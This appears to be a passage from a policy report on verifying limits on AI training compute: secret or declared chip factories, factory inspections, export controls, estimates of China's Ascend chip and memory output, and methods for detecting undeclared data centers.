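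Monitors could therefore restrict a state's output by controlling its scarcest input, even if they knew little about the others. But the state could redesign the chip, as in the last row, or use the ordinary memory found in gaming cards. The new chips would be worse at running large models, and a training run might need more of them to hold the same model. A state with hoarded dies or memory could also get around the limit, since it would need to make only the missing parts.

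### Three kinds of factory

People debating chip production outside an agreement often treat three cases as one. A state might build a secret factory, secretly divert chips from a declared factory, or openly use a declared factory to make chips without the mechanism.

| Case | What the other parties know | Main instruments | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret factory | Nothing at first | Equipment registers, satellite images, intelligence work | Older equipment is common and hard to trace |
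| Declared factory, secret diversion | The site and its reported output | Inspectors, cameras, wafer and memory accounting | A small false figure can hide many chips |
| Declared factory, open production | That the chips are uncovered | Equipment limits, negotiation, sanctions, production halts | The state may refuse to stop |

Cameras in a declared factory can't reveal a second factory elsewhere. Monitoring also can't stop a government from openly making chips outside the agreement, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They rely on export controls, diplomatic pressure and sanctions to deal with open violations, and on other ways to disrupt the project if these fail.

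### Could a state build a secret chip factory?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that it is infeasible to make frontier AI chips secretly today because the factory would have to be so large and complex, and they expect this to remain true in the coming years. Scher and Thiergart also think a secret chip supply chain would be very difficult to build. Few people know how to design and make such chips, so other governments could check whether any of these people had joined a secret project.

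Complexity is a bigger obstacle to a secret chip factory than size. A wafer holds about 60 dies as large as an H100's, so it yields 36 chips if 60% of the dies work. At that rate, a secret factory could make 10,000 H100s a year from only 23 wafers a month, while large commercial factories process tens of thousands. But the secret factory would need nearly every type of machine that a large one has, including EUV machines, and ASML ships only a few dozen of those a year.

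Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this protection weakens as the compute threshold falls, because a state could then use fewer and simpler chips. For example, TSMC made Nvidia's 2017 V100 chip without EUV machines. The V100 has about an eighth of an H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so 2,500 V100s could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit of the strictest proposed ban in 90 days. Making that many would take about 70 wafers. The older machines that print such chips are also harder to track than EUV machines, since ASML sells hundreds a year and the market for used ones is large.

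Even then, Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory would be easier to find than a hidden cluster able to break the same limit, so the search for clusters would fail first. The price of old chips supports this view, because a state that needs only 2,500 V100s can buy them used for far less than a factory costs. But an undetected factory could do more damage over time, since it would keep making chips.

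Their argument is also weaker if the state doesn't have to hide the whole chain. If it has hoarded dies and memory, it would need to hide only a packaging line, which is smaller and simpler than a fab. A state with a large chip industry might also hide an AI chip line inside a factory that officially makes phone chips. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-a-Mole* describes a fast-growing, state-backed network of factories around Huawei that circumvents US export controls. Outside analysts discovered the network, which suggests that factories are hard to hide, but analysts can find a factory without learning everything it makes.

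The best way to find a secret factory may be to follow its equipment. Aarne and Petrie propose random inspections to check that registered machines are still in the right factory and on the right production line. A missing machine would be an early warning, because a factory needs its equipment long before it can deliver chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also recommends watching for the construction of new factories and controlling materials such as silicon wafers. Scher and Thiergart estimate that setting up a system to track equipment and materials would take one to three years. They are unsure whether raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking.

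### Monitoring a known factory

Inspectors would try to account for every chip a declared factory makes. Scher and Thiergart think inspections, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits could be ready in less than a year. Only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include factory inspections, although six include some tracking of chip production.

Scher and colleagues would monitor chip production starting at the factories that make processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), then follow the chips through packaging, testing and server assembly. Monitors could largely ignore phone chips from the same factories, because current AI chips can be recognized by their large amounts of HBM and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. Future designs might be harder to recognize.

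One precedent for monitoring chip factories is the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, inspectors could continuously monitor the exits of former missile factories, weigh large vehicles as they left and X-ray some of them. Wafers would be easier to sneak out than missiles, because they don't need a large vehicle. The roughly 280 wafers needed to make 10,000 H100s fit in twelve standard carriers, which could leave in a van.

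Inspectors would therefore have to keep accounts of the factory's production as well as monitor what leaves it. A factory can overstate how many dies it rejects, just as it can overstate packaging failures. If it processes 20,000 wafers a month for chips the size of an H100 and reports that 59% of the dies work when 60% do, it gains 144,000 undeclared working dies a year. Counting wafers would not expose this, so inspectors would have to see the test results and watch the factory destroy the rejects.

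Memory provides a second check, because 144,000 H100s need 720,000 working stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If the stacks come from another country, the cheating state has to falsify a foreign company's records as well as its own. A state that makes its own memory controls both sets of records.

Some records of AI chip production probably exist already. Cankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that TSMC could tell monitors about every AI chip it has made. A government could still order a company to change such records.

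Inspectors also have to check that new chips contain a working mechanism, since a chip with a sabotaged one is effectively outside the agreement. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* surveys ways to detect tampering during production and finds that none is enough alone. It recommends combining several, with neutral verifiers and methods for sharing data without exposing companies' secrets. Aarne and Petrie suggest that some machines in factories that make guarantee processors be locked to the approved design, so that switching to another would require permission from the international body.

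Monitors would also need access to TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Taiwan's disputed status makes an ordinary treaty difficult, but Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a workable precedent. Although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

### When a state makes uncovered chips openly

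Scher and colleagues would halt a factory's AI chip production until monitors can track its output. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, other governments could confirm a full shutdown from satellite images and electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a worldwide halt is feasible because so few factories and equipment suppliers are involved, but they assess only technical feasibility, not sovereignty.

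If a government refuses to halt its own chip factory, the problem is political. Foreign suppliers could gradually slow a factory that depends on them by withholding spare parts, chemicals and repairs, but this would have little effect on a state that had already replaced those suppliers.

Aarne and Petrie concede that no mechanism can stop a country with independent chip production from making new chips without FlexHEG. This might take little more than leaving out the guarantee processor. They therefore expect states to keep renegotiating which chips need FlexHEG and the limits on uncovered clusters.

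A hardware-based agreement would thus bind a state that makes its own chips only while it wants to stay in. It would bind a state that buys all its chips more firmly, because that state can get only covered chips as long as its suppliers uphold the agreement.

The parties could at least slow down a state that leaves. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let them cap annual chip production at enough to replace aging chips and expand modestly, so that no state has spare factories it could use to build a stock outside the agreement. Members could usually buy AI chips from one another, but buying chipmaking equipment would require unanimous approval from an executive council that at first includes only the United States and China. The draft treats equipment more strictly because chips last a few years, while a factory can keep making them for much longer. Without the stricter rule,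 a country could join, build up its chip industry and then withdraw.

### Do export controls encourage more factories?

US restrictions on selling HBM and chipmaking equipment to China make it harder for China to make its own chips. But restrictions on finished chips give Chinese manufacturers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

Supporters of the controls emphasize the first effect. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argues that China cannot yet make frontier AI chips at the scale, yield or quality it wants, largely because of weaknesses in its chipmaking equipment. The committee wants the United States to close the remaining gaps in the rules and their enforcement. SemiAnalysis also considers the controls effective, as long as officials keep updating them, and says relaxing them would be a serious mistake.

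CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are meant to restrict China's computing power while the United States expands its own, so they could succeed even if China's chip industry grows. Measuring success by relative computing power may suit a race, but it is less useful for an agreement with a fixed compute threshold. A state with enough uncovered chips to exceed the threshold can break the agreement, however many chips its rival has.

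Critics worry that controls create the independent suppliers they are meant to hold back. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warns that a 2025 US rule limiting chip exports to many countries could help create an alternative AI "stack" (the hardware and software on which AI runs), with China leading open-source development. This is only indirect evidence about chip factories, because the argument mainly concerns open-source AI and countries other than China.

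China might also have pursued self-sufficiency without the controls. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told Congress that China is developing every layer of AI, from chips to applications. One of the national programs he cites dates from 2017, five years before the first broad US controls on AI chips. The controls may have increased Chinese investment in chipmaking, but nobody can observe how much China would have invested without them.

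Selling China more foreign chips would reduce demand for domestic ones, but any sold without a mechanism would add to the older chips that a later agreement would have to deal with. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) discusses a US policy that allows sales of Nvidia's H200, which it describes as about six times as powerful as the H20, the previous limit.

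Once covered chips exist, selling them while restricting chipmaking equipment would avoid this trade-off. Chinese buyers would have less reason to support domestic manufacturers, and the chips they bought would already be under the agreement. But China would have to accept lasting dependence on foreign suppliers that have cut it off before.

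## China's attempt to make its own AI chips

China comes closest to testing whether a state can make AI chips without foreign suppliers. US export controls cut it off from the best accelerators, chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei designs China's leading accelerators, the Ascend series. SMIC, a contract manufacturer in Shanghai, makes processors, and CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, is trying to produce HBM.

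### Processors without extreme-ultraviolet machines

SMIC has no extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so it uses older ones and exposes the finest layers several times. Its best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, according to Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026). TSMC's process for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, fits 224 million. Chipmakers label denser processes with smaller numbers of nanometers, and N+3 is in the 7-nanometer class. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5-nanometer equivalent this decade.

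Many of the dies that SMIC prints don't work. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of dies that work is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip with an area of 137 square millimeters and an assumed yield of 70%. With the same density of defects, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would work.

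The formula helps explain why Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is slower in H100e than the 910C it replaces. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimeters, while the 950 has two of about 400. At the phone chip's defect density, 18% of the larger dies would work and 35% of the smaller ones. One wafer would supply enough working dies for about seven 910Cs or 25 of the 950s, and the 25 slower chips would have more than twice the total speed of the seven 910Cs. The only direct figure for SMIC's 7-nanometer yield is 30%, which MForum.ru's Russian report *Китай нарастит производство передовых чипов в 5 раз за 2 года?* (2026) presents as a rumor.

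Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ widely. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* cites a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, based on unnamed sources, that China can process fewer than 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers and below. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity at about 50,000 wafers a month in 2025, and Patel and colleagues forecast 60,000 for 2026 and 80,000 for 2027.

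Even the lowest figure would be enough for Huawei's current plans. With a 30% yield and a quarter of the chips lost in packaging, making a million Ascend 950s a year would take between 5,000 and 6,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues also expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025. However, Huawei has to share this capacity. Manufacturing capacity limits China's chip designers more immediately than their design skills do, according to Liang and Li's *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (2026). SMIC is the only Chinese company that mass-produces such processors, and its factories as a whole ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*.

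Nikkei's sources say China wants to reach 100,000 wafers a month within two years and add another 500,000 by 2030. Missing equipment could slow that expansion. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that some machines the company had bought might not form production lines this year because it might not yet have the equipment that goes with them.

Huawei is also adding two factories. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that they could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines, but that it is unclear who owns them. Monitors who watched only SMIC would miss both factories.

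### Ascend chips against Nvidia's

The table gives peak speeds for 8-bit arithmetic, except for the 910C, which has no native 8-bit mode and is listed at its 16-bit speed. The speeds for the 960 and 970 are based on Huawei's plan to double performance with each generation.

| Chip | First available | Peak speed (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1 | About 3 |
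| Ascend 910C | 2024 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia B200 | Late 2024 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 (planned) | About 1 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 (planned) | About 2 | 14.4 |

The 950PR and 950DT share a processor. The PR version has slower memory and suits the first stage of answering a request, when the chip processes the user's text. The DT version has faster memory, which matters more for generating the reply.

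Huawei's chairman announced in September 2026 that the 960DT would arrive several months early, in the first quarter of 2027, as The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports. If it keeps to this schedule, Huawei will match the H100's speed about five years after Nvidia reached it. But Nvidia's B300 is already almost seven times as fast as the 950 in 4-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the companies' best chips to grow to a factor of about 17.5 next year.

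The gap is smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, Nvidia's B300 gives 3.4 times as much speed per dollar as the 950DT and the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

Huawei makes up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of the 910Cs, which together have the peak speed of about 295 H100s. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips, which match about 180 H100s if they are B200s, but each chip has more than twice the connection speed of a 910C. Huawei's next system is supposed to link 8,192 chips. At that size, every chip cannot communicate with every other at full speed, so performance will depend on how well the software keeps heavy traffic between neighboring chips.

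### A Chinese EUV machine

A working EUV machine would let SMIC print denser circuits with fewer exposures. Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, relays a Reuters investigation based on accounts from unnamed people close to a secret project in Shenzhen. They said a team including former ASML engineers completed a prototype in early 2025. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip at the time of the report. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The prototype was still in testing in June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *How The Extra Ultravoilet Lithographic Machine Became China's Project Manhattan?*.

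Start-ups are working on the light source separately. In 2026, Langdao Silex exhibited, but did not switch on, a source with an output of more than 15 watts. It said it needed three to five years to commercialize the technology. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares this output with the 11 watts of ASML's early machines in 2012, and notes that even the 125 to 150 watts of a later generation was far too little for mass production. The comparison overstates Langdao's progress, because Langdao seems to measure power where the light originates, whereas ASML measures what remains after mirrors have collected it.

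Another start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million in November 2026. *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026), a Russian report, quotes the founder's claim that the company's prototype can already help inspect chips for defects and develop the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography. Neither use requires a complete lithography machine, which also needs extremely precise mirrors and a system for positioning wafers. Epoch AI thinks Chinese machines probably won't arrive until after 2030, so the output estimates below assume that SMIC does without them.

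### The memory shortage

No Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. CXMT is the closest, and has sent several Chinese chip designers samples of HBM3E, the type that brings in most of the world's HBM revenue. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, CXMT planned to begin limited production by the end of 2026, although only 20% to 30% of its chips meet the specification. The figure is about 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader. In tests, CXMT's chips performed more like the previous generation, HBM3.

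Reuters attributed the yields, test results and production date to two people it did not name. CXMT did not comment, and the prospectus for its stock-market listing in July mentions no HBM project. The shortage is better supported, because Reuters also reported that Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised their chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory became more expensive.

CXMT is building a plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM, at a cost of at least $2.5 billion. It aims to finish the plant by the end of 2026, with a capacity of about 30,000 units a month. If a unit is a wafer, the plant could handle all the HBM wafers that SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to process at that time. If a unit is a finished stack, a year's output would equip only 90,000 Ascend 950DTs, which use four stacks each. Since early 2024, XMC, a smaller manufacturer in Wuhan, has been building a line for 3,000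 wafers a month, but it has not confirmed any production.

Earlier reports of Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were too optimistic. In 2024, Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* relayed a claim that CXMT was two years ahead of expectations. Two years later, CXMT was only starting limited production of a newer type of HBM.

#### Huawei's own designs

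Huawei says it designs the Ascend 950's memory itself but doesn't say who makes it. Tom's Hardware describes the 950PR's memory as HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to the low-power memory in phones, because it is slow for HBM and what appears to be a photograph of the chip shows it too far from the processor for HBM. If so, that would explain how Huawei could plan to ship 750,000 of these chips during an HBM shortage, since CXMT already makes phone memory in large quantities.

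The advance program of a 2027 engineering conference lists a more ambitious memory design from Huawei. According to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?*, another Russian report, the memory would have a 4,096-bit connection, twice as wide as in HBM4, the latest standard. It would join whole wafers face to face instead of running vertical wires through the silicon. This would be hard to manufacture, because one misaligned or faulty layer can ruin the stack. Huawei has published plans to use its own HBM in the Ascend 960.

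The Information contradicted those plans in November 2026, when it reported that Huawei had told some customers the 960DT would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and had asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Stan, who summarized the report in The Next Web, writes that it relies on smugglers, Huawei customers and others familiar with the supply chain, and that The Next Web has not independently verified it. SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020, and both South Korean companies say they follow the export rules.

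#### Smuggled memory

The smugglers described how they get around those rules. The United States bans exports of HBM that is not packaged with a processor, but judges a finished package by the speed of its processor. One smuggler therefore designs processors too weak for any data center and has firms in Asia package them with HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. The packages go legally to Hong Kong, and couriers carry them into mainland China in luggage and cars. Workshops there heat each package until the solder softens, lift off the memory and throw away the processor. Many of the memory stacks crack or warp in the process.

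Epoch AI estimates that smuggling provides enough HBM for about 80,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, but calls the estimate highly speculative. It counts unusual increases in the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors as sales of smuggled memory, and assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte. If the distributors charged more, the same revenue would mean less memory.

The Shenzhen broker's price of $4,000 for a unit of HBM3E suggests that smuggling is an expensive way to build a large stock. A unit holds 24 or 36 gigabytes, so each gigabyte costs $110 to $170. The four units needed for one 950DT would cost $16,000, nearly as much as Epoch AI assumes for the finished chip. A government could pay this for 10,000 chips, but would have trouble finding enough memory for a million.

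### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei does not publish its output, but Epoch AI estimates that it produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, close to the 805,000 that SemiAnalysis forecast, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. At its late-2025 rate of 132,000 H100e per quarter, Huawei would produce about 530,000 H100e in a year. Foreign parts made this output possible. Many of the dies came from TSMC, and most of the memory came from South Korea.

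For 2026, Epoch AI adds up how many chips each source of memory could support. The conversions to H100e in the table are approximate.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably Chinese phone-type memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
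| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, but it fits Huawei's revenue forecast less well. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. For 1.5 million chips, that would be $8,000 per chip, down from about $9,400 the year before, even though prices were rising. Huawei based the forecast on orders it already had, so it may have sold more since. If it hasn't, the estimate of 1.5 million may be too high.

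The figure for Chinese HBM is also uncertain. CXMT and XMC would have had to deliver about a million stacks to equip 240,000 chips in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with reports that no Chinese company makes HBM in volume.

Huawei's output might not grow in 2027. Epoch AI expects the HBM stockpile, which supplies most of the 910C's memory, to run out in 2026. It estimates that Chinese HBM could support about 1 million H100e a year by 2028. If that figure grew at a steady rate from 120,000 in 2026, it would reach about 350,000 in 2027. If Huawei also made another 750,000 chips like the 950PR and smuggled as much HBM as in 2026, its total for 2027 would be around 770,000 H100e, slightly less than in 2026.

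### What China could make alone

An agreement would have to account for what China could make after foreign supplies of chips, dies and memory had stopped. The table extends the estimates for Chinese HBM in three ways. First, it includes Alibaba and other designers, which also want CXMT's HBM. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of that HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. If the other designers get as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei does, total Chinese output is roughly 30% to 50% higher than Huawei's alone. Second, the table considers that China could keep making chips with phone-type memory. Third, it considers that HBM production could start a year later than Epoch AI expects.

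| Assumption | 2026 (H100e) | 2027 (H100e) | 2028 (H100e) | Time to make 100,000 from January 2027 | Time to make 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Chinese HBM, one year late | Almost none | 120,000 | 350,000 | 10 months | 30 months |
| Huawei, Chinese HBM | 120,000 | 350,000 | 1 million | 3 to 4 months | 20 months |
| All Chinese designers, Chinese HBM | 155,000 | 480,000 | 1.5 million | 2 to 3 months | 16 months |
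| The same, plus 750,000 chips a year with phone-type memory | 535,000 | 860,000 | 1.9 million | Under 2 months | 13 months |

The time China would take to make 1 million H100e varies less between scenarios than its yearly production does, because rapid growth in 2028 makes up for a slow start. Even in the most pessimistic scenario, China would make 100,000 H100e before the end of 2027, which could complete a training run as large as the largest of 2025 in 90 days.

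All four rows assume that SMIC and CXMT keep their imported machines running. Tom's Hardware attributes SMIC's growth partly to its continued purchases of foreign equipment. If suppliers refused to provide spare parts and repairs as well as new machines, output would fall as the existing machines wore out, but no public estimate shows how fast. Without any foreign machines, China would make very few AI chips today.

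The chips with phone-type memory are the least certain part of the total. Huawei built them to process prompts, but they could probably also train models, because training, like prompt processing, does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory. However, their slow memory would leave the processors idle more often.

### A slow rise or a steep one

Analysts disagree about how quickly China will escape the memory shortage. Epoch AI predicts that if Huawei has only Chinese HBM, its output will stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the United States should keep its controls.

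Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT will assign to HBM each month. These rise from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI allows for gradual growth within each year and for a five-month delay between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. Together, these adjustments cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, so multiplying year-end capacity by twelve would give a much steeper rise.

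*Escape Velocity*, by the American research firm Futurum, puts the HBM gap at "one cycle, not one decade". Futurum expects China to reach HBM4-class memory in 2028 and to catch up in processors between 2027 and 2028. Its argument relies partly on the claim that CXMT is already shipping the equivalent of HBM3E in 2026, but the reported yields and test results suggest that CXMT is less advanced.

Futurum also points to Huawei's AI chip revenue, which it says rose from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. That quarter alone would be nearly two-thirds of the $7.5 billion that Tom's Hardware gives for all of 2025. Huawei earned much of this money with TSMC's dies and Samsung's memory, so the revenue is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can do alone.

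There are better reasons to expect a steep rise. CXMT made a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it can pay for new factories. Its three existing factories can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, and its expansion plans could take the total past 600,000. If its HBM yield rose from 25% to SK Hynix's 70%, it would make almost three times as many working stacks from the same wafers. But CXMT earns a gross margin of about 85% on ordinary memory, its main business, so without government pressure it has little commercial reason to switch those wafers to HBM, most of which fails its tests.

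Much of the disagreement is about whether China can catch up with the United States, but even Epoch AI forecasts that output will grow more than eightfold in two years, from 120,000 to 1 million H100e, though it would remain tiny next to Nvidia's. Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case for 2030, in which China's HBM production grows 18-fold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e that year, close to the world's total AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

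By then, memory might no longer be the limit. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows from about 3 times to 9 times. Huawei's response is to stack one processor die on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but it doesn't plan to use this in an Ascend chip until 2030. At the 70% yield per die assumed for the phone chip, about half of all two-die stacks would work. With 800-square-millimeter dies and the same defect density, only about 1% would.

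### Training on Ascend

Chips that are hard to train on would be less useful to a state that wanted to break a training limit. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had this problem when it tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch AI they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. CANN, Huawei's software for programming the chips, is much less mature than Nvidia's, and Huawei reported only 5,270 monthly active developers in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*.

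Huawei has had more success with its own models. In 2025 its researchers reported they had trained Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend processors. At six operations per parameter for each token, the training took about 10²⁵ FLOP, which is ten times the limit in the strictest proposed ban and roughly half of what GPT-4 took. The report comes from the company that sells the chips, and its engineers know them better than any customer does. But a government planning a secret training run could probably call on those engineers.

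Running models on Ascend is already routine. DeepSeek optimized its V4 model for the chips before releasing it in April 2026, and it plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, or about 80,000 H100e, in a data center in Inner Mongolia. The Straits Times reports that these chips will be used to run models, and that leading Chinese developers still rely largely on Nvidia for training. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's own data center in the region, at Horinger, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data center.

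Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for several more years, but will accept the extra cost of Chinese ones when they have no choice. Huawei reported using 30% of its chips' peak speed to train a later Pangu model on about 6,000 processors. At 30%, a state would need about 430 H100e instead of 320 to break the strictest proposed ban in 90 days. If Huawei makes 350,000 H100e in 2027, it will produce 430 in about eleven hours.

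## Finding data centers that were never declared

Chips that a state has made, bought or smuggled outside an agreement cannot train a model until they are in a building with enough electricity and cooling. Other governments can search for that building, which limits how large a single hidden site could be. They can also estimate the most computing power that could be missing in total by adding up all the chips ever produced and subtracting those they can trace.

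### Chips produced minus chips traced

Koopmanschap and Barten do this subtraction with Epoch AI's data, starting from the 4.5 million H100e that do not belong to a named company. They expect researchers could trace much of this too, leaving on the order of a million H100e untraced, which is their rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster anywhere.

The bound is imprecise because it is a small difference between two large estimates. A 5% error in the world total would be about a million H100e, as large as the bound itself. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April it removed about a million H100e from the "other owners" category because it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's Nvidia chips. Epoch AI says its totals are most reliable for Nvidia, which discloses some of its shipments, and least reliable for Amazon's Trainium chips. This helps a little, since the smuggling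 cases Epoch AI lists all involve Nvidia chips.

Identifying a chip's owner does not reveal where the chip is. Nvidia, for example, did not find roughly 50,000 Megaspeed chips. If the suspect is a government, it can tell a company where to put its chips, so knowing the company's name does little to help find them.

For a suspected state, subtracting only the chips that inspectors have seen is safer. For China, the remainder would be as uncertain as the smuggling estimate, which has a range of 1.3 million H100e, and inspectors could not use it to locate the chips.

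### What an open search has found

Epoch AI also runs the largest public search for AI data centers. It starts from news, company announcements, social media and building permits, then looks for the sites in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. After a newspaper reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, for example, the team searched one county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with a known Amazon site in Indiana. The team found other sites by accident while looking for one of Meta's.

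The size and number of a site's cooling units also indicate how much power it uses. Epoch AI estimated the capacity of seven cooling towers at a Google data center in Nebraska from the size of their fans, and the result almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. Its model can in principle be wrong by a factor of two, though Epoch AI has not seen errors that large.

Koopmanschap and Barten use a 15% share of world capacity as evidence, but that figure is now out of date. It came from only the first 13 sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%.

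This is impressive for a small team using mostly public sources, but a treaty search would be harder. The owners mostly weren't hiding their sites, and most of the sites are in the United States, where many local governments publish permits. The sites are also very large. The 96 that Epoch AI lists have a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment, or about 157 megawatts each on average, while 10,000 H100s need around 10 megawatts. Epoch AI warns that it may miss obscure sites and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of computing power.

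The method also works outside the United States. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images, company disclosures and other evidence that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e. Because the estimate relies partly on disclosures, it shows that outsiders can measure a Chinese site they know about, which is easier than discovering one.

### How detection changes with size

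Koopmanschap and Barten examine the signs that would reveal data centers of several sizes. The table applies to sites that use H100s and that no one has tried to hide.

| Capacity (H100e) | Power draw | Cooling equipment | Other buildings and sites with similar cooling or power use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Many cooling towers or large chillers | The largest cryptocurrency mines, heavy industry |
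| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers | Cryptocurrency mines, factories, large hospital campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Smaller air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatt | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Many mid-sized commercial buildings |

A data center with 10,000 H100e has cooling equipment that is large for its building. The computers fit into about 2,000 square meters, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. At 1,000 H100e, the chillers look like those on many other buildings, and at 100 H100e, nothing outside the building is distinctive.

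The best test of this reasoning is a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts. It missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four sites are too few to show at what size detection starts to fail. A classifier that could recognize half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection might work well down to 4 megawatts or start to fail just under 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100e rests on this single open study. They say the study is enough to show that detection is possible at that size, but not that smaller sites are undetectable, because intelligence agencies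 may have better methods. They don't say how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centers, which matters when the search covers a whole country.

#### Electricity use

Electricity records offer a separate way to search for undeclared data centers, because most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data center's use stays high and fairly flat. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, with 70% confidence, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the estimate for the larger sites is probably too low, because it misses company-owned and Chinese data centers.

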